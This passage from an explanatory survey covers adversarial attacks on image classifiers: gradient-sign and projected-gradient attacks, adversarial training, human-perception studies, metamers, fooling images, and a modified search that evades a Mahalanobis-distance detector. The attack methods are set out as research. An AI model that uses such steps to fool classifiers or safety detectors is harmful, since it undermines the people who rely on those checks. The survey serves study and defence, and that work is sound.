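If the direction of each change is random instead, the typical shift is only

4/255 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.06.

When the classifier converts scores to probabilities, a shift of s multiplies the odds of "bird" against "truck" by exp(s). The random change therefore raises the odds by about 6%, which a tester would never notice. The aligned change multiplies them by about 18 billion. If the classifier had put the odds against "bird" at a billion to one, it would now label the truck a bird with about 95% confidence. (Values that are already at 0 or 1 can't move any further, so the real shift would be somewhat smaller.)

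Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs only one step:

new image = image + limit × (sign of the gradient at each pixel value).

For a classifier that really is a simple sum, no other change within the limit does more damage than this attack. One such classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, and the added pattern had no visible relation to the difference between a 3 and a 7. The attack also worked on deep networks. One CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

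Deep networks aren't simple sums, however, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests how closely they behave like them. Many networks divide their possible inputs into a huge number of regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The paper found that a photograph and its adversarial version lay in different regions, whereas they would usually share one if the linear argument were exactly right. A line drawn in the direction of the attack also crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the argument's basic assumption. The arithmetic still shows how thousands of harmless changes can add up to a large one, but we shouldn't read 23.6 as a prediction for any real network. It also leaves open why networks have such directions and whether those directions follow real patterns in the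 photographs.

### Searching in small steps

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to take short steps and recompute it after each one. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, works like this:

1. Choose a photograph, a limit such as 4/255 per pixel value, and a smaller step such as 1/255. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
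3. Move every pixel value up or down by one step, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever a value has strayed further from the original than the limit allows, or has left the range from 0 to 1, pull it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 a few dozen times, then start again from other random points. The classifier fails on this photograph if any of the runs ends in a wrong label.

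A more thorough search for changes that fool a classifier lowers its measured robust accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues trained a network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 93.2% when the search took 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% when it took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

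They also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for five images from each of two collections. The runs ended at many different images, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks based on the gradient wouldn't do much better. It is weaker evidence about attacks that don't use the gradient, and no evidence about changes outside the limit, such as rotating the picture.

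### Training against the search

Madry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a formula:

minimise, over the weights, the average over the training photographs of [the maximum, over all permitted changes, of the loss on the changed photograph].

The attacker maximizes the loss inside the brackets, and the trainer adjusts the weights to minimize that maximum. In practice, training uses the result of projected gradient descent in place of the exact maximum. A classical theorem by John Danskin implies that adjusting the weights on that result reduces the worst-case loss, as long as the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

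A network that resists a one-step attack can still fail against a stronger search, so testing with only the one-step attack can be misleading. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on their one-step attack, and its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. Madry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks with a limit of 8/255. It correctly labelled 95.1% of the images altered by the one-step attack but none of those altered by a multi-step search. It labelled only 90.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, so it had evidently learned to exploit something in the way the one-step attack altered the images.

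A network of the same design, trained on images altered by the multi-step search, scored 45.8% against a 20-step attack, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. The network also had to be large. Small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

The digit results are an example of what success might look like. The search had to make much larger changes to fool the resistant MNIST network, and at a straight-line distance of about 4, many of these changes altered the digit itself. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis describes a 9 that loses part of its loop and becomes a 7 or a 4, and an 8 that loses its middle left and becomes a 3. He takes this as a sign that the network recognizes the same digits we do, though he notes that some meaningless pixel patterns remain.

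The network's weights suggest that part of its resistance came from simple thresholding. Madry and colleagues found that it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three only scaled the brightness of single pixels and set everything below a threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. This suits digits, where nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, but a bird's plumage has many intermediate shades. Thresholding can't be the whole explanation, because when Madry's team built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple attack still fooled it on every test image.

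### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the leading network scores 73.71%, and it classifies 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained this network on about 300 million synthetic images in addition to real ones. Another network, which adds a filtering step called MeanSparse, scored higher, at 75.28%, but a different attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

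On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best score on the leaderboard as 62.12%. That network also uses MeanSparse, so a better-adapted attack might lower this figure too. The highest published score, about 71%, is not on the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous record, a little under 60%, by 11.4 points after adversarial training on DataComp-1B, a very large collection of images from the web.

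These resistant networks make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Bunzel compared all 186 networks on the leaderboard with networks that had no adversarial training. On ImageNet, the resistant networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. The ImageNet leader scores 78.8%, while the best ordinary network scores 91.0%. Someone choosing a bird classifier might therefore have to accept more errors on everyday photographs to get fewer errors on slightly altered versions of them.

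Progress since 2017 has been substantial, but even the best CIFAR-10 network fails on more than a quarter of the test images, for changes of at most eight brightness levels. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes, on different amounts of synthetic data of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula of the form

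loss = A ÷ (network size)^α + B ÷ (number of training images)^β + E.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Converted to accuracies, the predicted losses imply that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

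### When the picture no longer shows its subject

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling at 90% arose because some of the altered images no longer fit their original labels, rather than because networks of this kind can never fully learn the categories. They showed three people the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network had failed on, and asked them to choose a label for each and rate their confidence as high or low.

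The people got about 64% of these images right, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If we assume they would have correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

The team also gave the images to GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid by this rule. Some had become too murky to show anything. But for 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else.

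Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the people's estimated score to 96.46%. The network still fails on 1,902 valid images, so the invalid ones explain only part of its failures. The attack didn't cause all the failures either, since the network was wrong about 6.32% of the unaltered photographs, which accounts for roughly 632 of the 2,629 failures.

The human figures are rough because all three people belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are so small that even the originals can be hard to make out. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact number. A tiny, meaningless change is enough to make an ordinary network misclassify an image, and such a change rarely casts doubt on people's labels. With a resistant network, the search makes the largest change the test allows, which is more likely to alter something people notice. Testers therefore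 need to have people check more of a classifier's apparent failures the more closely it follows the human concept.

GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly, well below the people. This is some evidence about the robustness of multimodal models, but it doesn't measure their robust accuracy, because the attack was aimed at a different network. A search that used GPT-4's own gradient would probably cause more errors. Outsiders can't run one because GPT-4's weights are secret, though they can on multimodal models with public weights. RobustBench doesn't provide robust accuracy for 2026 models, since its newest entry dates from 2024. We therefore can't infer from these models' good scores on ordinary photographs that they would still tell birds from non-birds after small changes to the images.

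### Wormholes in human perception

Gaziv and colleagues used larger changes and more people to study the overlap between human and machine boundaries. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine familiar categories, including "bird", and altered the photographs using four versions of the same network. One version had ordinary training, and the other three were trained against changes of 1, 3 or 10 in straight-line distance. For each photograph, the networks produced one altered copy that moved away from the correct category and one that moved towards each of the other eight.

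The 119 participants took the test online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants then chose from nine buttons in random positions, with no time limit. The researchers mixed in pictures of plain circles and triangles to measure how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected the results accordingly.

Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but changes of size 30 made with the network trained on changes of size 3 often changed their answers. When these changes were meant only to disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. People chose a particular new category about 60% of the time when the changes were aimed at it, compared with 11% by chance. Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one perceived category to another "wormholes".

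The size of the change alone can't explain the effect, because people recognize pictures just as well after random changes of the same size. The researchers also tried blending in a real photograph from the target category, up to the same limit, and people chose that category no more often than they did for unaltered pictures. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

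But a change of 30 is much larger than those in the standard tests. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, it moves every value by about 20 brightness levels. The ImageNet tests allow four levels (4/255), which is a straight-line distance of about 6 if every value changes by that much. The wormholes show that people can change their minds over a distance that is short compared with the gap between two photographs, but not that they would do so at the size that fools an ordinary network.

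The format may also exaggerate how convincing the pictures were, because participants had to choose one of nine animals and couldn't answer "none of these". When the researchers started from random static instead of a photograph, people chose the intended category 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories often looked unconvincing. A person who sees something vaguely like wings and has to pick an animal will probably pick "bird" without believing the picture shows one.

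The nine buttons are still unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of network, because every participant had the same nine. Adversarial training had moved the network's boundary towards places where people's answers also change. The match was incomplete, since people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second network with the same training did. Stronger adversarial training didn't always help either, since the network trained at 10 was less effective at disrupting people's recognition than the one trained at 3.

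Davis cites this result as a reason to hope that better training can fix the problem. A commenter on his essay suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making networks rely less on certain features. The wormholes are evidence against that suspicion, but they also show that such training soon runs out of reliable labels, because by a distance of 30 the starting photograph's label is often wrong for the altered image.

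### Small changes that sway people slightly

Earlier experiments don't settle whether changes too small to alter an image's content affect only machines, because many of the images tested didn't look like normal photographs in the first place. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict which label a machine would give to a misleading image, even when the image looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers, agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance.

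Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, designed an experiment to detect a very weak effect. They made two altered versions of a photograph of, say, an omelette, pushing one towards the label "cat" and the other towards a different label. Participants viewed the two side by side for as long as they wanted and chose the one that looked more like a cat. Both plainly showed an omelette, so the visible content gave no reason to prefer either.

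When the changes were at most two brightness levels, people's choices matched the networks' choices 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This difference was statistically reliable across 389 participants and grew as the changes got larger. A network that was not used to make the images matched those networks' choices 85.3% of the time.

To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers ran a version of the experiment, with "bird" among the target labels, in which people chose between each altered photograph and a copy with the same pattern added but flipped from left to right. The flipped pattern has the same overall size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. People still tended to choose the version with the correctly placed pattern. In the omelette experiment, people gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on which label the question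 named, so they weren't just choosing the sharper picture.

When participants had to name what a single image showed, they made few errors even with changes of 16 brightness levels, so these results don't mean that people mistook the omelette for a cat. The changes slightly influenced people's choices when they had no other basis for choosing, but could completely override the visible content in a network's classification.

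People therefore also have boundaries close to ordinary photographs, but small changes affect their choices much less. An ordinary network will classify a dog as an ostrich after a change of two brightness levels. A change of that size moves people's choices by about two percentage points, and only when they have to compare two nearly identical pictures. People also can't wrongly include non-birds in the same way, because human judgment decides what counts as a bird.

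The experiments probably understate how far people can be swayed. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgment, so researchers found every image in these studies by searching on an artificial network, hoping the result would also work on people. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds, and expect to find more wormholes using networks that match human vision more closely.

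## Testing large changes that the classifier ignores

A small-change search looks for a picture that gets a new label but still shows the same thing. A tester can also do the reverse by changing a photograph of a bird until people no longer see a bird, while requiring that the classifier still label it "bird". An image that meets both conditions is a false inclusion, and comparing it with the original photograph shows which parts of a bird are not necessary for the label.

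### The conditions of the test

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, writes the search as two conditions on the changed image x′:

distance from x to x′ > a set minimum, and label of x′ = label of x.

A changed image that meets these two conditions shows a fault only if it also meets a third, which is that people no longer see a bird in it. Only people can check the third condition. The first two aren't enough because photographs of two different birds are typically about 130 apart, and a good classifier gives both the same label.

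A picture of a bird can be changed until it shows something else that people recognise, such as a pineapple, or until it shows only coloured noise. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) count only the first kind of change. This is fairer to a classifier with a fixed list of labels, which has no correct label for noise. They also limit the distance between the original picture and the changed one, because otherwise any photograph that the classifier mislabels as a bird would count as a changed version of every bird picture. Borji's images mostly end as noise, so the two sets of results measure different failures.

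### Different pictures with identical scores

A standard ImageNet classifier turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores, so a vast number of images must share the same scores. Much of this invariance is desirable, since a bird classifier should ignore which way the bird is facing. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call invariance excessive when the classifier also ignores changes to what the picture shows.

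To find out how much a network ignores, they built one that discards nothing. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and the calculation can run exactly backwards. Only 1,000 of the numbers serve as scores, and the other 149,528 have no effect on the label. The network mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, against 28.7% for VGG19, a widely used network of the time. The attack has three steps:

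1. Run one image through the network and keep its 1,000 scores.
2. Run a second image through and keep its other 149,528 numbers.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 labels. The researchers could combine almost any image content with any set of scores this way. They then used a gradient search to match the scores approximately in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't be run backwards, and found the same failure.

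Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the standard loss, which rewards only predicting the label. If the beak is enough to label every training photograph, learning to detect wings as well does little to reduce the loss. On handwritten digits, they trained a second classifier on the values that the network didn't use for its scores, and it recognised the digits even more accurately than the network did.

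Their remedy trains the two classifiers against each other. The second learns to predict the label from the unused numbers, and the main network learns to prevent this, which forces the evidence into the scores. They tested this on digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the correct label, then removed the pixel from the test images. An ordinary ResNet made no errors in training but got 73.8% of the test images wrong. The reversible network got 57.1% wrong with the standard loss and 34.7% with the new one, which is a large improvement but still a high error rate for a task as easy as reading digits.

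### Resistance that goes too far

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same label for every change to an image within a set limit. If some of those changes replace the subject of the picture, the network learns to ignore them too. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that replace the subject but leave the network's label the same.

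Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a straight-line distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of size 19 will therefore call the pineapple a goldfinch. If it ignores only smaller changes, it may still react to larger ones that people wouldn't notice.

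Let d be the distance from a photograph to the nearest image that people would label differently. If a classifier is trained to keep its label under all changes up to some limit, a limit above d enforces at least one wrong label, while a limit below d leaves the classifier free to misjudge harmless changes larger than d. For a photograph of a goldfinch, this conflict would disappear if the distance measure placed every picture of a goldfinch closer to the photograph than any picture of something else. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label each new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

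The researchers measured the effect on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks then resisted large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest training example of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the image to resemble that example as closely as a per-pixel limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

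One of the tested networks had a mathematical proof that it would label at least 87% of the test digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images, its answers matched the original digit 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its original label, which was no longer right for many of these images.

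Among the images that people relabelled at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained adversarially at that limit never did. The sample is small because people relabelled only about a fifth of the automated images at that limit. But the undefended network also did better than networks trained at a range of other limits, including limits below 0.1.

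A network can ignore large changes and still score well on the ordinary test by relying on clues that are both predictive and very hard to disturb. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and still does after changes of 0.4 per pixel. People don't recognise an 8 this way. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described are also predictive patterns that people don't use, but they reverse under tiny changes, while the pixel count stays predictive under large ones. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

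There is less evidence for bird classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues cite an example in which a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit, made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. The problem probably affects few photographs at today's limits, but it already appears on CIFAR-10, in the altered images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. A network that kept the original label on those images would have had higher robust accuracy by ignoring what people saw.

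### Images that match a network's internal activity

The reverse test can also be based on the network's internal activity. A metamer is a synthetic image that produces the same internal activity in a network as a chosen real image. The word comes from the study of human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activity at a chosen stage of the network nearly matched the activity for a photograph. Each stage uses only the previous stage's output, so all later stages also match, including the label. The researchers kept a metamer only if the activity matched far more closely than it would for a random pair of photographs and the network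 gave the metamer the same label as the photograph.

The experiments covered ten networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. In each experiment, about 20 people assigned each image to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs and were easy to recognise. Recognition fell at later stages and came close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. People's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern, so the images didn't resemble some other category.

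Neither labelled training nor reliance on texture explains why the metamers are hard to recognise. Networks trained without labels produced metamers that were just as hard to recognise at the final stages. Training on images with misleading textures makes networks rely more on shape, but networks trained this way did no better than standard ones.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise in every version the researchers tried, whereas training on random noise of the same size gave no such benefit. People still recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs, and having only 16 answers to choose from probably raised their scores. A tester can't reliably infer the result of this test from a robustness score. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robust accuracy and how well people recognised the metamers was only 0.31, which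 could easily be due to chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted small changes equally well, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more easily.

This benefit is compatible with the harm that Tramèr and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Tramèr and colleagues' digit experiments measured only the final label, for changes within a fixed limit. A network can give a goldfinch and a pineapple the same label while its internal activity for the two is quite different, in which case the pineapple is not a metamer of the goldfinch. Adversarial training can make a network's internal activity more informative about what people see and still make the network more likely to keep the same label when it should change.

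Passing the metamer test proves little by itself because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a model that copied its input would pass. Its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. Failing is more informative. If a metamer of a bird from the last stage looks like static, the network has discarded everything people use to recognize a bird while keeping all the information it uses to answer "bird".

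### Metamers that people or other networks can read

Two studies from 2025 changed the search and got more recognisable images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) matched several networks at once. The program took ten steps to match the activity in one network, then moved to the next, cycling through them for 40,000 steps. With four convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of the image, the late-stage metamers looked recognisable. Other networks gave late-stage metamers the intended label about 42% of the time on average, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments.

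When four networks must all accept an image, a change that only one of them ignores won't work, so more of the real subject has to remain. But the 42% measures recognition by other networks, not by people. The method also worked badly with transformers, a newer type of network that compares all parts of an image with each other. Sets of standard transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks still failed to label correctly, so an image can look natural without showing what it is supposed to show.

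Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for such changes without using the network's gradient. An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the lists, favouring pictures whose activity at a chosen stage of the network is as far as possible from that of a reference image, while the score for one label, such as "cup", changes as little as possible. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, the images on average ended up 271 from the reference, about twice the usual distance between two photographs, and the score fell by 34%.

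A good classifier should ignore many of these differences. Maximising the distance in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at a middle stage of the classifier changed texture and colour, and maximising it at a deep stage changed the object's pose or added more copies of the object.

Twenty-five people sorted the images into 12 categories. They did better with images from the adversarially trained network at every stage, but the gap narrowed with depth as that network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. The generator had learned from natural pictures, so it steered the search away from static. People may have recognised the images partly for this reason, and the method could miss the strangest images that a network accepts.

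### Keeping full confidence as the picture dissolves

Borji moved images as far as possible from their originals and looked at how people, other networks and standard safeguards responded. The search takes steps that lower the loss for the correct label. If a step leaves the image closer to the original than the minimum distance, the program pushes it back out, the opposite of the projection in the usual attack.

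On CIFAR-10, the source network, a ResNet-18, kept the correct label on every image with nearly 100% confidence, up to a distance of about 16. Spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, a distance of 16 changes each value by about 74 brightness levels. Borji compared this result with the accuracy of a second network, VGG-11, which was not used to make the images, and with a pilot test on five people. As a control, Borji also tested both the second network and the people on photographs with random noise of the same size.

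| Minimum distance | Source network | VGG-11 | VGG-11, random noise | People | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

Borji uses VGG-11 as a stand-in for human recognition, and most of the paper's "human" results come from stand-ins like this. The pilot suggests that VGG-11 is a poor stand-in. At the largest distance, it still labelled nearly half the images correctly, while people labelled 8% correctly and chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. If the pilot result holds, using VGG-11 greatly understates the gap between the source network and people. But the 8% is one correct answer out of 12, and the paper gives an uncertainty range of 0 to 25%.

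VGG-11 is also a misleading stand-in for people on random noise, which hurt it far more than the designed changes did. Borji's explanation is that the search has to preserve the label, so part of the distance comes from changes that don't destroy the object, while random noise has no such restriction. People's results were close under the two conditions, with the designed changes easier at some distances and harder at others, and five people are too few to tell whether the conditions differ. On ImageNet photographs, the order reversed for CLIP, a third stand-in, which recognised 33% of the images with the largest designed changes and 61% of those with random noise of equal size. The finding that random noise does more harm therefore holds for networks on CIFAR-10, but nobody has shown it for people.

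### Alarms and defences

Borji tested several alarms for unfamiliar images, each set to go off falsely on 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Two of them, one based on low confidence and the other on the overall size of the scores, flagged none of the altered images, because the search had driven the network's confidence up. A standard check on whether confidence matches accuracy also showed almost no error, because it counted the original label as correct even when the picture had become coloured noise.

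A third alarm measures how far the activity near the network's last stage lies from its usual activity for photographs of each class. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how much the activity normally varies in each direction. It flagged every image, even at a distance of 1. But an attacker can include the same measure in the search:

minimise (loss for the original label) + λ × (Mahalanobis distance),

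where λ sets the weight of the second term. With λ at 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The network still kept every label, and the images stayed just as far from the originals. They also evaded a second alarm fitted to different photographs, so the attacker doesn't need to know the alarm's exact settings. In a small vision transformer, the alarm was weaker from the start and never caught more than half of the images.

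One detector variant seemed to resist the adapted attack, but when Borji checked it on new photographs, it raised false alarms on 77% of them. Its threshold had been tuned on the same photographs used to fit the detector. A tester should measure false alarms on new photographs before trusting any detector.

The defences did no better. At the largest distance, the search preserved the label on 99% of images when the network first compressed them as JPEGs and on 100% when it randomly resized them. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy also kept the label every time. Across the CIFAR-10 defences, resistance to small changes was almost uncorrelated with resistance to this attack (−0.02).

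These figures are weaker evidence against the defended networks than they seem, because they measure only whether the label stayed the same. Any useful classifier must accept images far from a given photograph, including other photographs of the same kind of thing, so even a perfect bird classifier would "fail" on this measure. A more relevant test is whether people can recognise the images that each defended network accepts. The metamer experiments suggest that images made with an adversarially trained network would be easier to recognise, even if the search succeeds just as often.

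### What transfer can tell us

If a second network also labels the noise "bird", that suggests a shared pattern rather than a quirk of the first network. Borji measured how often a second network kept the label and found rates of about 97% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ten ImageNet classes. The ImageNet rate fell to zero at the largest distance.

High transfer on MNIST is weak evidence of a shared odd pattern, because the altered digits probably still look like digits, and a second network would label a legible 7 as a 7 anyway. Transfer is informative only when people can no longer recognise the image. The CIFAR-10 results at a distance of 12 come closest to this. People recognised 9% of the images made with ResNet-18, while VGG-11 kept the label on 50% and the small transformer on 25%. Guessing would give 10%. The other networks still detected something in these images that people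 did not. It could be a shared pattern, or a faint trace of the original object that networks trained on tiny pictures pick up more easily.

The results were also lopsided. ResNet-18 kept the label on only 23% of the images made with VGG-11, and the two convolutional networks kept it on 13% and 16% of those made with the transformer. Most of what the transformer accepted was therefore specific to it. Feather and colleagues similarly found that other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers of standard networks. When people could recognise a network's metamers, other networks tended to recognise them too, and adversarial training made the metamers easier for both. These findings suggest that adversarial training removes some of a network's quirks, and they are hard to explain if most of what networks wrongly ignore is common to all of them.

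However, a failure to transfer doesn't prove that the cause was an accident of fitting. These comparisons mostly involve networks of different designs, and one design may consistently pick up a real pattern that others miss. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, offer some evidence that design matters. They took 80 image classifiers from 15 families of designs and fitted each to predict activity in two areas of the human visual system. They then made 9,000 metamers, each preserving the predictions of one whole family. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, the metamers changed the predictions of their own family by 0.087 and those of other families by 0.413.

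The low figure for the metamers' own family is expected, since that was the aim of the search. The pattern of transfer between families was nearly the same from one set of photographs to another, with a reliability of 0.977 out of 1. This result is more informative, because random accidents in individual networks would be unlikely to produce such a stable pattern. The study concerns predicted brain activity rather than labels, so it doesn't show how many false inclusions bird classifiers of the same design would share.

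## Testing images built from noise

A tester can also start the search from random static instead of a photograph, and change it until the classifier confidently labels it "bird". If people can't recognise anything in the result, it is a fooling image. Such images lie far from every photograph, in a part of image space that neither test photographs nor adversarial training covers. A classifier limited to a fixed list of labels has no correct answer for static, so the label "bird" counts against it only when its confidence is high.

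### Evolved robins and penguins

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) coined the term "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their examples look like static or abstract patterns, but AlexNet labelled them "robin", "peacock" and "king penguin", among other things, with at least 99.6% confidence.

An evolutionary algorithm produced the images, using the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image so far for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. At each step it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random and runs AlexNet on it. If the copy gets a higher probability for any label than the image kept for that label, it replaces that image.

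The results depended on how the program stored an image. In one version, every pixel had its own numbers, which started out random, so the images still looked much like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, although the images for 45 labels reached 99%. In the other version, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position. The formula combined functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so a single change could add stripes or symmetry to the whole picture. These images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for natural photographs.

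The patterned images did worst on cats and dogs, which have many ImageNet labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a pattern typical of one breed also raises the scores of similar breeds, which splits the probability between them. The same could happen with ImageNet's 59 bird labels. A tester who looks only for images with 99% confidence in "goldfinch" could miss images whose combined probability across all the bird labels is just as high.

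Many of the patterned images contain something typical of their label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The patterns often repeat, and removing some copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall arrangement of an object, since it accepted images with more copies of a part, such as a fox's ears, than the real object has.

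A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, gave 64% of the patterned images the same label as the first, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. However, both networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6% of the images. Agreement on the label fell to about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design. The images therefore seem to combine patterns that many networks respond to with quirks of the network used in the search.

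### Why confidence rises far from the photographs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a common kind of network becomes almost certain of its label at points far enough from the origin, the all-black image. The result covers networks whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The proof then goes as follows:

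1. Take almost any image and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The results lie on a straight line that leads away from the all-black image.
2. The regions have flat sides and no dents, so a straight line that leaves a region can't enter it again. Since the number of regions is finite, the line eventually stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading labels have exactly the same rate, one of them pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
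4. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the leader's probability approaches 100%.

With two labels, if one label's score is 1 higher than the other's, its probability is 73%, and if it is 10 higher, its probability is 99.995%. This arithmetic can make the network nearly certain that an image shows a bird even when the image doesn't resemble one.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because their values can't exceed 1, so Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They multiplied random noise by an increasing factor α until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically happened at α = 8.1. They then cut every value above 1 back to 1 to make valid images, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. At α = 8.1, every original value above about 0.12 ends up at full brightness, so these images are mostly white with darker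 specks.

The network labeled noise confidently even without extreme changes. Its average confidence was 82.5% on smoothed noise, compared with 94.9% on test photographs. When a gradient search changed each value in the noise by up to 0.3, average confidence rose to 100%, although the images still looked nothing like the training photographs.

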